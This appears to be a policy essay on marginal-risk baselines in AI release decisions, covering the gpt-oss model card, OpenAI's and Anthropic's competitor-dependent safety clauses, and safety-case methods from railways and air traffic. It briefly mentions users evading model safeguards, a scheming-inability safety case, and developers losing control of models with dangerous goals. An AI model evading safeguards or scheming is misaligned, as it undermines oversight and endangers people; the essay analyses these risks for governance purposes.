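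In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach that threshold in its tests. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI found that on most tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level.

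In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open models from other developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They did not fine-tune the other open models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens their conclusion that it adds little risk. But the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in these tests. "Minimal marginal risk" here means a small increase, and Wallace and colleagues do not say how large an increase would have been too much.

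The finding about "another open model" can also hold even if no single rival matched gpt-oss on every test, because one rival may match it on one test and a different rival on the next. DePuy similarly compared the features of its hip implant with different predicates. The problem is milder for AI, because an attacker can download several models and use each for what it does best. But switching between them takes effort and skill, and a novice may not know which model to trust on which question.

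The comparison with o3 has a different weakness. It understates how much a novice who cannot evade o3's safeguards gains from gpt-oss. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that does not refuse, as an upper limit on what someone could get from o3 by evading its safeguards. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below this version on all but one of the biology tests they ran themselves, and the two scored about the same in tests with the non-profit SecureBio.

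In cybersecurity, o3 was the only baseline. Every version of gpt-oss scored below it, and no model solved any of the most realistic exercises without hints. These results support the claim that gpt-oss was not very capable in absolute terms. They provide little evidence about what gpt-oss added to other open models, because Wallace and colleagues did not test those models on the cybersecurity exercises.

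They acknowledge most of these limits, calling their results noisy and pointing out that test scores leave out other factors that affect risk, such as how easy a model is to run or fine-tune.

Marginal risk is still part of the debate over open weights. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but most evaluations don't make that comparison systematically. The framework reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for open models that surpass the best closed ones. An open model that always stayed a year behind the best closed models would therefore never face the strictest scrutiny, however dangerous it became.

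The same framework warns that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm will follow. People may fine-tune the model later, and better reasoning makes a model more useful to anyone who gets past its safeguards. The framework therefore recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new comparison.

### A baseline fixed in 2021

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry by comparison with a baseline. A model reaches the threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is instead what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024.

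Fixing the year keeps the baseline from shifting as new models are released. If models were compared with current tools, each capable release would make the next one look less significant. With a 2021 baseline, a model that makes dangerous tasks much easier than they were before today's chatbots still counts as doing so, even if ten other models do the same. OpenAI's policy separately allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but this does not change the threshold.

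A trial run today cannot recreate the conditions of 2021. Researchers can block today's AI tools, as Hong and colleagues did, but web pages, scientific papers and videos have changed since then, and language models wrote some of the text now online. Participants may also have learned things from AI before the trial begins. As time passes, researchers have to guess more about how the control group would have done in 2021.

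Using a fixed year as the baseline can also overstate the model's effect. Suppose better videos and cheaper equipment have raised novices' success rate from 4 to 7 per cent since 2021, and a new model raises it to 9. The rate has more than doubled, but three of the five percentage points came from the videos and equipment, so an assessor would have to subtract them to isolate the model's effect.

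OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, repeats the 2021 wording for the second of its three tiers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The first tier, which mentions no year, covers models that have only a minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", or that give experts minor help. If today's search engines count, a model could fit both tiers, because it could have a minimal advantage over search engines that already include AI and still give a novice meaningful help compared with 2021. The sensible reading is that the higher tier takes precedence, but the example shows that the baseline can easily change between tiers of the same scale.

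The 2021 wording may not last. The Free Press Journal reported in August 2026 that OpenAI is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds set in the framework.

### What a release decision changes

The best argument for marginal analysis is that a developer controls only its own release. If everyone who would misuse a new model could do the same harm with an existing one, withholding it would deprive honest users of its benefits without preventing any harm. NTIA adds that considering marginal risk helps the government avoid imposing stricter rules on open models than on alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

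Critics can reply that the existing risk may itself be unacceptable, since often nobody has formally approved the models that serve as the baseline. NTIA accepts this point and denies that an unsafe open model is fine as long as equally unsafe ones exist. Defenders of marginal analysis can correctly answer that refusing the new release would not make the old models safer, but this only shows that the release changes little. A regulator who finds the existing risk intolerable still has a reason to act on all the models together.

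The answer is also weaker if the alternatives can change. In the invented example, suppose some users have found a way around the safeguards of the previous, closed model, so they can already succeed 15 per cent of the time. Releasing the new model's weights then appears to add nothing. A month later, the developer repairs those safeguards, and the best remaining alternative is an open model with a success rate of 12 per cent. The released weights now add 3 percentage points, and the developer can no longer withdraw them. An assessor should therefore ask how long the alternatives will remain available, as well as how good they are today.

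Small additions can also accumulate, as in other cases of baseline creep. If five successive releases each add 3 points, the success rate rises from 12 to 27 per cent. Wallace and colleagues give this as a reason to consider absolute risk too, because a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump. A baseline fixed in 2021 would also show the accumulated rise, since the last model would be 23 points above that baseline but only 3 above the previous release.

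People now use AI for almost any research they do, so a control group without it no longer represents ordinary life. But if the control group can use AI, the trial does not measure the total effect of AI. Researchers could solve this with three groups: one without AI, one with the models already public, and one that also has the new model. Comparing the first two groups would show how much risk existing AI has added, and comparing the last two would show how the new model would change that risk.

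Such a trial would be expensive. With the invented rates, researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 5 and 15 per cent. The difference between 12 and 15 per cent matters more to the release decision, and they would need about 2,000 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had about 75 in each group.

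## AI safety policies that use other developers' models as the baseline

A marginal risk claim usually supports a single release. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written comparisons with other developers' models into their standing safety policies, so a competitor's actions can change which safeguards they apply or how long they delay a model. The baseline in these policies is what the rest of the industry has released or is about to release.

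### OpenAI's adjustment clause

When OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to meet four conditions:

- It will rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
- It will publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It will assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
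- It will keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The announcement does not specify what OpenAI's safeguards will be more protective than, but the natural reading is the safeguards of the developer whose release prompted the change. If that developer's safeguards stop 50 per cent of attempts at misuse and OpenAI's stop 99 per cent, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stop 51 per cent and still be more protective. The fourth condition therefore requires least of OpenAI when the competitor's safeguards are weak, which is when OpenAI is most likely to use the clause.

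The third condition is stricter, but it also depends on the competitor. OpenAI has to compare the risk with and without the adjustment, and the competitor's model is already on the market in both cases. The more harm people can do with that model, the less difference OpenAI's own safeguards seem to make. The condition also sets no number for the margin that "meaningfully" allows.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the week OpenAI published it. OpenAI (2026) still described the *Preparedness Framework* in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August may change the clause.

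### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risks below acceptable levels. This criterion was absolute, although Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the policy reached version 3.4 in July. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

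Competitors matter in two parts of the new policy. One concerns marginal risk analysis, which Anthropic defines as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower, given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. If Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it has to report:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
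- how the comparison affected its risk assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or developing better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve it too. These rules make the marginal-risk argument harder to use quietly, but if the board and the trust both approved, Anthropic could still go ahead however high the industry-wide risk was.

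The other part is an appendix of commitments about competitors, which was already in the February version. Two of the three commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

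| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
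| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

One careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from both commitments to delay. If one rival is careful and another, equally close to a highly capable model, is careless, the first commitment does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because the careless rival cannot make a strong safety argument. Neither applies if Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are, since both depend on evidence. The company adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it does not commit to doing so.

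The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* made a similar complaint about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. It called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

Even when Anthropic is ahead, the delay can last only as long as its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead and its closest rival keeps working, the commitment ends after about three months, whether or not the safety argument is ready.

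### Whether the commitments already apply

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold for automated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

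The two statements are compatible, but they make the appendix hard to apply. The first two commitments concern highly capable *models*. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or when it expects them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic expects to develop such a model "imminently", or whether it expects its competitors to.

The non-profit evaluator METR had already found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold earlier, by mid-July. METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. A developer whose absolute risk is low does not need a marginal argument, and Anthropic wrote in its July policy that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen.

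Anthropic can also delay a model when no commitment requires it. Amodei announced in November that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and described the delay as proactive. This is some evidence that the appendix sets a minimum and doesn't fully describe what Anthropic will do. But Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, so outsiders can't verify the length of the delay.

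### Comparison with a railway reference system

Both policies use an existing system as a baseline, as EU railway law does, but a competitor's model would meet few of the conditions that law sets for a baseline.

A railway reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, so a railway company can argue that an equally safe new train is acceptable too. OpenAI's clause applies when a competitor's system is high-risk and lacks comparable safeguards, so that system becomes the baseline because it is dangerous. Anthropic's special rules for marginal risk analysis similarly apply when the industry-wide risk is already high. A developer using these clauses argues that its own model changes little because the danger already exists. Both companies could say that their system is "at least as safe as" an existing one, but only the railway company has given a reason to find the risk acceptable.

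The railway rule also requires that the country making the change would still approve the reference system today. OpenAI's clause has no such condition. If OpenAI had developed the competitor's system, OpenAI's own unadjusted requirements would presumably have prevented its release.

The remaining railway conditions require similar functions, interfaces, operating conditions and surroundings. For AI models, the equivalents would include what a model can do, who can use it, what it costs and whether the developer can monitor its use. A competitor's model that only a few vetted customers can use is not comparable to one that anybody can use. Anthropic promises to compare capabilities and safeguards, which covers some of these factors. OpenAI's promise to confirm that the risk landscape has changed could also cover them, but the announcement does not list what OpenAI would check.

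A railway company also works from the reference system's safety analyses or records. AI developers know much less about each other's models. Anthropic commits to matching its competitors' safety measures only "as far as we can tell". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends withholding parts of another METR report by saying they could show competitors how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but withholding those parts also gives competitors less information for a safety comparison.

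An independent body examines how a railway company has applied the method to a significant change. Anthropic requires outside review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version has significant redactions, or if the Trust asks for a review. Relying heavily on marginal risk does not by itself trigger an outside review.

The second commitment in Anthropic's appendix is much closer to the railway rule, because its baseline is a group of competitors who can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. The comparison is with their "overall" reduction of risk, so Anthropic could presumably offset a weaker safeguard in one area with a stronger one in another, as the French decree seems to allow for tramways.

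### The argument for taking competitors into account

Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. The argument needs four premises:

1. Withholding the model prevents little harm, because the same harm can happen through competitors' models.
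2. Competitors will not hold back because this developer does.
3. A developer that falls behind loses much of its ability to make AI safer.
4. The developer can judge the first three premises accurately, even though it profits from going ahead.

The first premise applies better to misuse than to accidents. An attacker who needs one capable model can use a competitor's if this developer withholds its own. But competitors' models do not make a developer less likely to lose control of its own. Suppose three developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of such an accident. The chance of at least one accident is about 2.97 per cent. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 1.99 per cent, a reduction almost as large as that developer's own 1 per cent risk. That risk should therefore count in full, even though it is only about a third of the total.

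This distinction matters for models that automate AI research. Anthropic's recommendations for them cover both misuse and the possibility that developers accidentally train models with dangerous goals. A marginal argument could be sound for misuse but not for dangerous goals.

The second premise conflicts with Anthropic's hope of influencing the industry partly by setting an example. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If competitors copy Anthropic's good practices, they may also follow when it lowers its standards. A plausible reply is that competitors copy cheap safeguards but not expensive delays, but a developer would have to argue this for each safeguard. It cannot call its competitors' risks unavoidable if its own conduct affects those risks.

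The third premise has some merit, because researchers can best study the problems of the most capable models when they have access to them. But the premise sets no limit on how much risk the research is worth, so a developer could use it to justify staying at the frontier at any level of danger. Amodei does set a limit of sorts. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

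The fourth premise is hard for outsiders to check. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including the delay of an earlier Mythos model. Calvin's description is slightly too strong, since the first commitment in the appendix still binds Anthropic when it has a clear lead. The costly decisions are evidence that Anthropic does not always put commercial interests first, but they do not show that it can accurately estimate the effect of its own release, particularly when it knows so little about its competitors' models.

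### Three developers

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have an equally capable model whose safeguards are not ready. If one of them releases its model anyway, there will be six additional serious cyberattacks a year. A second release adds one more, because some attackers find that model easier to obtain, and a third adds another. These numbers are invented. Alder releases first, then Birch, then Cedar.

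| Developer | Attacks per year added by its release | Attacks per year prevented if it alone later withdrew its model |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 6 | 1 |
| Birch | 1 | 1 |
| Cedar | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 3 |

The three models are equally dangerous, but Alder's release looks six times as bad as Birch's only because it came first. Once all three are available, withdrawing even Alder's model would prevent only one attack, since most attackers would switch to Birch's or Cedar's. If each developer reports only the attacks it could prevent by withdrawing its own model, the reports cover three attacks in total and omit the other five that withdrawing all three models would prevent.

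The developers can also cite one another's models before any have been released. If each expects the other two to release next week, each estimates that its own release will add one attack, and all three release. If each expects the others to wait, each estimates that its own release would add six attacks, and all three wait. Their expectations come true in both cases, so a rule that permits releases that add little risk can lead to either eight additional attacks or none.

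OpenAI's clause avoids this circle because it requires an actual release by another developer. Anthropic's first commitment is more vulnerable because it lapses if a competitor seems likely to develop a highly capable model soon.

Defenders of the clauses can point out that once Alder has released its model, Birch and Cedar can prevent only two of the eight attacks by waiting. If releasing puts them in a position to do safety research that prevents three attacks elsewhere, it is better than waiting. This is correct, and it makes Alder's decision the most important. But the first developer to release is likely to be one of the least careful. Anthropic warns that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if others paused. Under competitor-dependent policies, their releases can also become the safety baseline for everyone else.

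An assessor could remove the advantage of going second by calculating how many attacks each model adds in every possible order of release and taking the average. Each of the three developers would then be responsible for 2⅔ of the eight attacks. If the limit were two attacks per developer, Birch and Cedar would pass when judged by the actual order, but all three would fail when judged by the average.

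### Limiting the total risk

One remedy is to report the total risk alongside the marginal risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by an AI governance research organisation, describes the company's risk reports as a way to signal when it considers the industry-level risk too high. In the example, Birch would have to report the eight attacks alongside its own one. This would not directly prevent any attacks, but it would be easier for regulators to see that somebody needed to deal with all three companies.

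Developers can also use a baseline that stays the same as new models are released. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers work that would otherwise require one of a small number of leading specialists, and a world with only the best AI models of 2023 is given as an example of the baseline. If Alder, Birch and Cedar each compared their model with a world that had none of the three models, each would report six attacks. Adding their reports would give 18 attacks, which overstates the total, but no developer could make its model look harmless by releasing it last.

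However, a fixed baseline is used only to decide whether a model is dangerous. A developer might still weaken a dangerous model's safeguards because a competitor has done so. Anthropic also defines the baseline less clearly in its recommendations for safeguards than in its threshold. For weapons that are not novel, it recommends a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but does not specify whether the comparison is with having no AI or with having a competitor's model.

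Joint thresholds would remove much of the reason for clauses that depend on what competitors do. In his November essay, Amodei proposed letting regulators block the training or deployment of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Alder could then not release its model until the safeguards were ready, so Birch and Cedar would have no unsafe release to cite. In its policy, Anthropic says outside governance of all relevant frontier developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations.

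Common Dreams reports that some AI safety experts think Amodei's proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. Congressman Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks stopping development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Even a joint threshold for each model would not limit the total risk across models. If a model with the required safeguards still led to half an additional attack a year on average, and attackers did not simply switch between models, ten such models would lead to five additional attacks a year. The regulator would have to set a limit for the whole industry or tighten the requirements as the number of models grew.

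A national threshold also leaves out foreign developers. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American developer held back by the threshold could soon cite a comparable foreign model. The threshold could still delay the first dangerous release by several months, giving defenders time to fix the software that attackers would target.

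## Testing and repairing a comparative claim in a safety case

An AI developer comparing its model with a rival's can make the same mistakes as a town comparing shuttles with buses. This table lists six defects an assessor can look for, with invented examples.

| Defect | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline stated | "The shuttle is at least as safe." | Ambiguity |
| Baseline changes between claim and evidence | The claim refers to careful drivers, but the crash figures cover all drivers | Error (ambiguity if the claim refers only to "human drivers") |
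| Exposure or conditions do not match | The shuttles run only by day, but the buses' record includes nights | Error |
| Baseline is itself unsafe | The shuttles are as safe as buses with worn brakes, so the operator calls them safe | Error |
| Harms left out because the old system never caused them | Nobody considers a shuttle that loses its data connection and stops on a level crossing | Error |
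| Margin chosen after the results | The shuttles injure 8 per cent more people, so the operator announces a 10 per cent margin | Error |

An author can fix an ambiguous claim by explaining what it means, but fixing an error requires better evidence or a weaker claim. Removing an ambiguity often exposes an error. For example, once the operator specifies "careful drivers", readers can see that crash figures for all drivers do not support the claim.

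*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, lists 33 fallacies in eight groups. The linguistic group includes vagueness, ambiguity and equivocation (using one term in two senses). Making a comparison under mismatched conditions fits "unjustified comparison", and leaving out harms fits "omission of key evidence". Relying on an unsafe baseline resembles an "appeal to common practice".

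None of the 33 fallacies in Greenwell and colleagues' taxonomy clearly covers a margin chosen after the results are known. They left out deliberate deception because they assumed that safety arguments do not contain it. But an honest engineer can also choose a margin too late, and the finished document may not show this, so the assessor needs a dated record of the choice.

Two of the researchers independently reviewed three real safety cases and together found 45 fallacies. One of the cases was a nine-page argument for letting aircraft fly closer together over Europe. Each reviewer flagged two ambiguous passages in it, but not the same two. Since one careful reader is not enough, an assessor could ask two people to write down separately which baseline, harm and exposure they think a claim refers to. If their answers differ, the claim is ambiguous.

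Another of the three cases concerned a single air traffic organisation for Europe. According to Greenwell and colleagues, its arguments were meant to preserve the current level of safety, but its top-level goal was only that "the airspace is safe", with no mention of that baseline.

Similar faults occur in AI safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an incomplete top claim, inadequately defined terms and unresolved "defeaters" (specific reasons to doubt an argument). Two reviewers each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters and then criticised each other's work.

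### Where the baseline belongs in the notation

Safety engineers often draw an argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) names two common notations, Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In CAE, the arguments explain how evidence or sub-claims support a claim. Claims near the top tend to be vague, so engineers have to break them down until evidence can support each part.

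GSN also has boxes for context and assumptions, and EUROCONTROL adds one for safety criteria. The *Safety Case Development Manual* gives an example in which the top claim is that a change to an air traffic service will be acceptably safe. One option in the criteria box is that the risk of an accident is no greater than it is now. An assumption box contains the claim that people accept the current service as safe. The current service is therefore both the baseline for comparison and something assumed to be safe enough already.

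EUROCONTROL explains that context boxes elaborate on the argument but are not part of its logic. Only the branches of the tree have to end in evidence, so an author who mentions the baseline only in a context box can complete every branch without anyone having measured the baseline's risk. It is better to name the baseline in the claim, describe it in the context box, and support its risk with evidence in a separate sub-claim.

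*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses side claims, which justify a step in the reasoning. A comparison needs a side claim explaining why the old system's record is relevant to the new system's routes, traffic and users.

### The shuttle claim, rewritten

"The shuttle is at least as safe as a human driver" compares a vehicle with a person and leaves most slots of the general form empty. Suppose the shuttles will replace human-driven minibuses of the same size on the same timetable. The claim could then read:

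> The shuttles will use software version 4.2 and a remote supervisor, and will run on routes 1 and 2 between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., never in snow. They will cause no more injury events per million vehicle-kilometres than human-driven minibuses would cause there, judging by the region's minibus records from 2021 to 2025. An injury event is one in which a passenger, a member of staff or anyone in the street dies or needs hospital treatment, including after a fall inside the vehicle. The margin is zero and the confidence is 95 per cent. The claim covers 2027 but ends early if the software changes.

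Vehicle-kilometres are a fair unit here only because the shuttles keep the minibuses' size and timetable. The baseline uses the whole region's records because the minibuses on routes 1 and 2 drove too little to give a reliable rate. If they covered two million kilometres in five years and the regional rate was 0.5 injury events per million kilometres, they would have had only one event on average. But the regional baseline includes other kinds of street, so somebody has to show that routes 1 and 2 are comparable to the region as a whole.

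| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The region's minibuses had 0.5 injury events per million kilometres | Accident reports, hospital records and odometer readings | An audit finds that a third of the events involved larger buses |
| Routes 1 and 2 are as dangerous for a minibus as the region's other routes | Traffic counts, speeds and crash records for each street | Routes 1 and 2 have half as much traffic and far fewer crashes |
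| The shuttles cause at most 0.5 injury events per million kilometres | Simulation and track tests at first, then injury counts from service | The whole confidence interval for the shuttles' rate is above 0.5 |
| The analysis covers hazards that minibuses never had | A search that starts from the shuttle's design, and incident reports from trials | A shuttle stops on a level crossing, and nobody had considered this hazard |
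| The shuttles in service match the ones tested | Software records and vehicle inspections | A shuttle in service is running version 4.3 |

If the confidence interval in the third row includes 0.5, the result is undecided. The fourth row requires a search for other hazards, because Greenwell and colleagues accept an argument based on the absence of known hazards only after a sufficiently exhaustive search.

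The claim adds everyone's injuries together, so it would allow more injured pedestrians if fewer passengers fell. A town that rejects this trade-off needs a separate claim for each group. It also needs a separate claim about deaths, because a death and a broken wrist both count as one injury event.

### Whether a comparison can be enough

A claim that the minibuses were acceptably safe belongs one level above the five sub-claims, next to the comparison. EUROCONTROL's manual describes a cover-up test for finding unnecessary or misplaced parts of an argument. If we add the claim as a sixth sub-claim and then cover it, it still follows from the other five that the shuttles are at least as safe as the minibuses. We need the claim to conclude that the shuttles are acceptably safe.

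A comparison can be enough when the only decision is which of two options to choose. If the town has to run either the minibuses or the shuttles, it can choose the safer one without deciding whether either is acceptable. A regulator who can refuse both also needs evidence that the minibuses were safe enough.

Air traffic management separates these two questions. EUROCONTROL's manual uses a "unit" safety case for an ongoing service and a "project" safety case for a substantial change to it. The project case normally covers only the risks that the change creates or modifies. It relies on an assumption, or on evidence from the unit case, that the situation before the change was "at least tolerably safe". Once the changed service is running steadily, engineers can update the unit case to set a new baseline. The manual dates from 2006, but EUROCONTROL has since listed a later version alongside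 the guidance on Regulation 2017/373.

In *The Generic Safety Argument*, a set of training slides, Fowler (2008) uses the example of a plan that reduced the vertical distance between aircraft at high altitude over Europe from 2,000 to 1,000 feet. In his version, the risk of an accident has to be within a target level of safety, no higher than before, and as low as reasonably practicable. He states separately the assumption that the earlier service was tolerably safe.

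The evidence included about four years of experience over the North Atlantic and a five-year programme of simulations covering 11 key areas of European airspace. The simulations mattered because the Atlantic experience could not show how the change would work in Europe.

Even this careful example is incomplete, because "no higher than before" does not specify the exposure over which risk is measured. The change was meant to make room for more traffic. If flight hours rose by 20 per cent and the risk per flight hour stayed the same, the expected number of accidents would also rise by 20 per cent.

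Plateaux explains that Regulation 2017/373 also allows exceptions to the rule that a service must be as safe after a change as before. A provider can justify a temporary reduction in safety if a later improvement will offset it, or a permanent one if it has other beneficial consequences. In both cases, the provider must still meet the separate requirement that the change not create an unacceptable risk.

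### The argument over an absolute floor

The case for an absolute safety floor is clearest when the baseline is bad. Suppose the region's minibuses had three injury events per million kilometres instead of 0.5, and the shuttles have 2.8. The shuttles would pass the comparison but fail a floor that allows at most one event per million kilometres, regardless of the minibuses' record.

Opponents can reply that nobody can prove the floor should be one event per million rather than two. If the number comes from the accident record of older vehicles, the floor is still a comparison with those vehicles, but one that is no longer updated.

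Experience in air traffic management supports part of this objection. Engineers there often take absolute limits from risk classification schemes, which specify how often events of each severity may occur. EUROCONTROL warns that people misuse these schemes when they do not know how the numbers were derived. Like a comparative claim, an absolute limit depends on details that its users need to know, including whether it applies to the whole service or one component, which airspace and traffic it assumes, and whether it is still valid. Fowler recalls that early attempts to use such schemes for the closer-flying plan gave some "very misleading results".

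The objection is weaker against a floor that is only a backstop. A town can reject a shuttle that causes ten events per million without proving that a limit of one is better than a limit of 1.2. The exact limit matters only for systems close to it, and a regulator could ask for more evidence before deciding on those.

Opponents also argue that compliance with a floor is equally hard to measure. This is true of a completely new system, because both tests require the shuttle's own injury rate. By the rule of three, it takes six million kilometres without an injury event to show that the rate is below 0.5 per million kilometres, and three million to show that it is below a floor of one. Testing against the floor also requires no minibus records, so it avoids the uncertainty in the baseline.

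Comparing risks works better than measuring total risk when most of the system stays the same. If an operator replaces only the door motor, the engineers can compare the old and new motors without measuring the risk of the whole shuttle, because the other risks stay the same as long as the motor does not affect them. A comparison without a floor therefore makes most sense for a small change to a system already shown to be safe. A floor is most useful for a new kind of system, or when nobody has shown that the baseline is safe.

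### What can wait until deployment

A developer could correctly object that nobody can fill the confidence slot before the shuttles carry passengers. Suppose 20 shuttles each drive 60,000 kilometres a year. They would need five years to drive six million kilometres without an injury event, but the rewritten claim applies only to 2027. After one year without an injury event, the town could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the shuttles' rate is below 2.5 per million kilometres, which is five times the minibuses' rate. The town must either find relevant evidence elsewhere or make a weaker claim for the first year.

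But most of the slots require decisions rather than measurements. The town can and should fix the baseline, the harm, the population, the exposure unit and the margin before any shuttle runs, so that nobody can pick them to suit the results. It must also define the operating conditions from the start, though it can begin with quiet routes in daylight and make a new claim before adding busier ones.

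The town also has to measure the baseline before it replaces the minibuses, because it cannot observe them afterward. If it later wants to know how often passengers fell without reporting it, or how often a minibus nearly hit a cyclist, there may be no record.

Engineers can also compare some proxies before deployment. A proxy is something measurable that affects risk, even if nobody knows by how much. *Annex IV to ED Decision 2017/001/R* (2017), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), gives the example of a control tower switching from paper to digital strips for tracking flights. Controllers handle equal amounts of traffic with each kind of strip while cameras and eye-trackers measure how long they look down. Looking down for longer increases the risk because controllers may be slower to notice a conflict between aircraft.

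EASA's guidance gives the example criterion that the digital strips cause no "significant increase" in the time controllers spend looking down. The word "significant" does not specify how large an increase is acceptable. EASA acknowledges that proxies do not express risk in a uniform measure. A provider therefore cannot calculate whether fewer wrong departure routes would make up for controllers looking down longer.

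The provider can establish the precise injury rate later, but it needs a plan for measuring it from the start. Under the same guidance, the safety assessment has to specify what the provider will monitor after the change to check whether its assumptions still hold. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* proposes linking measurements from operation to the risk model behind the safety case.

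The plan should state how many injury events will lead the town to suspend the shuttle service. The chance of three or more in the first year is only about 2 per cent if the shuttles are as safe as the minibuses, but about 94 per cent if they are ten times as dangerous. Three would therefore be a reasonable threshold, provided that the town chooses it before the service starts.
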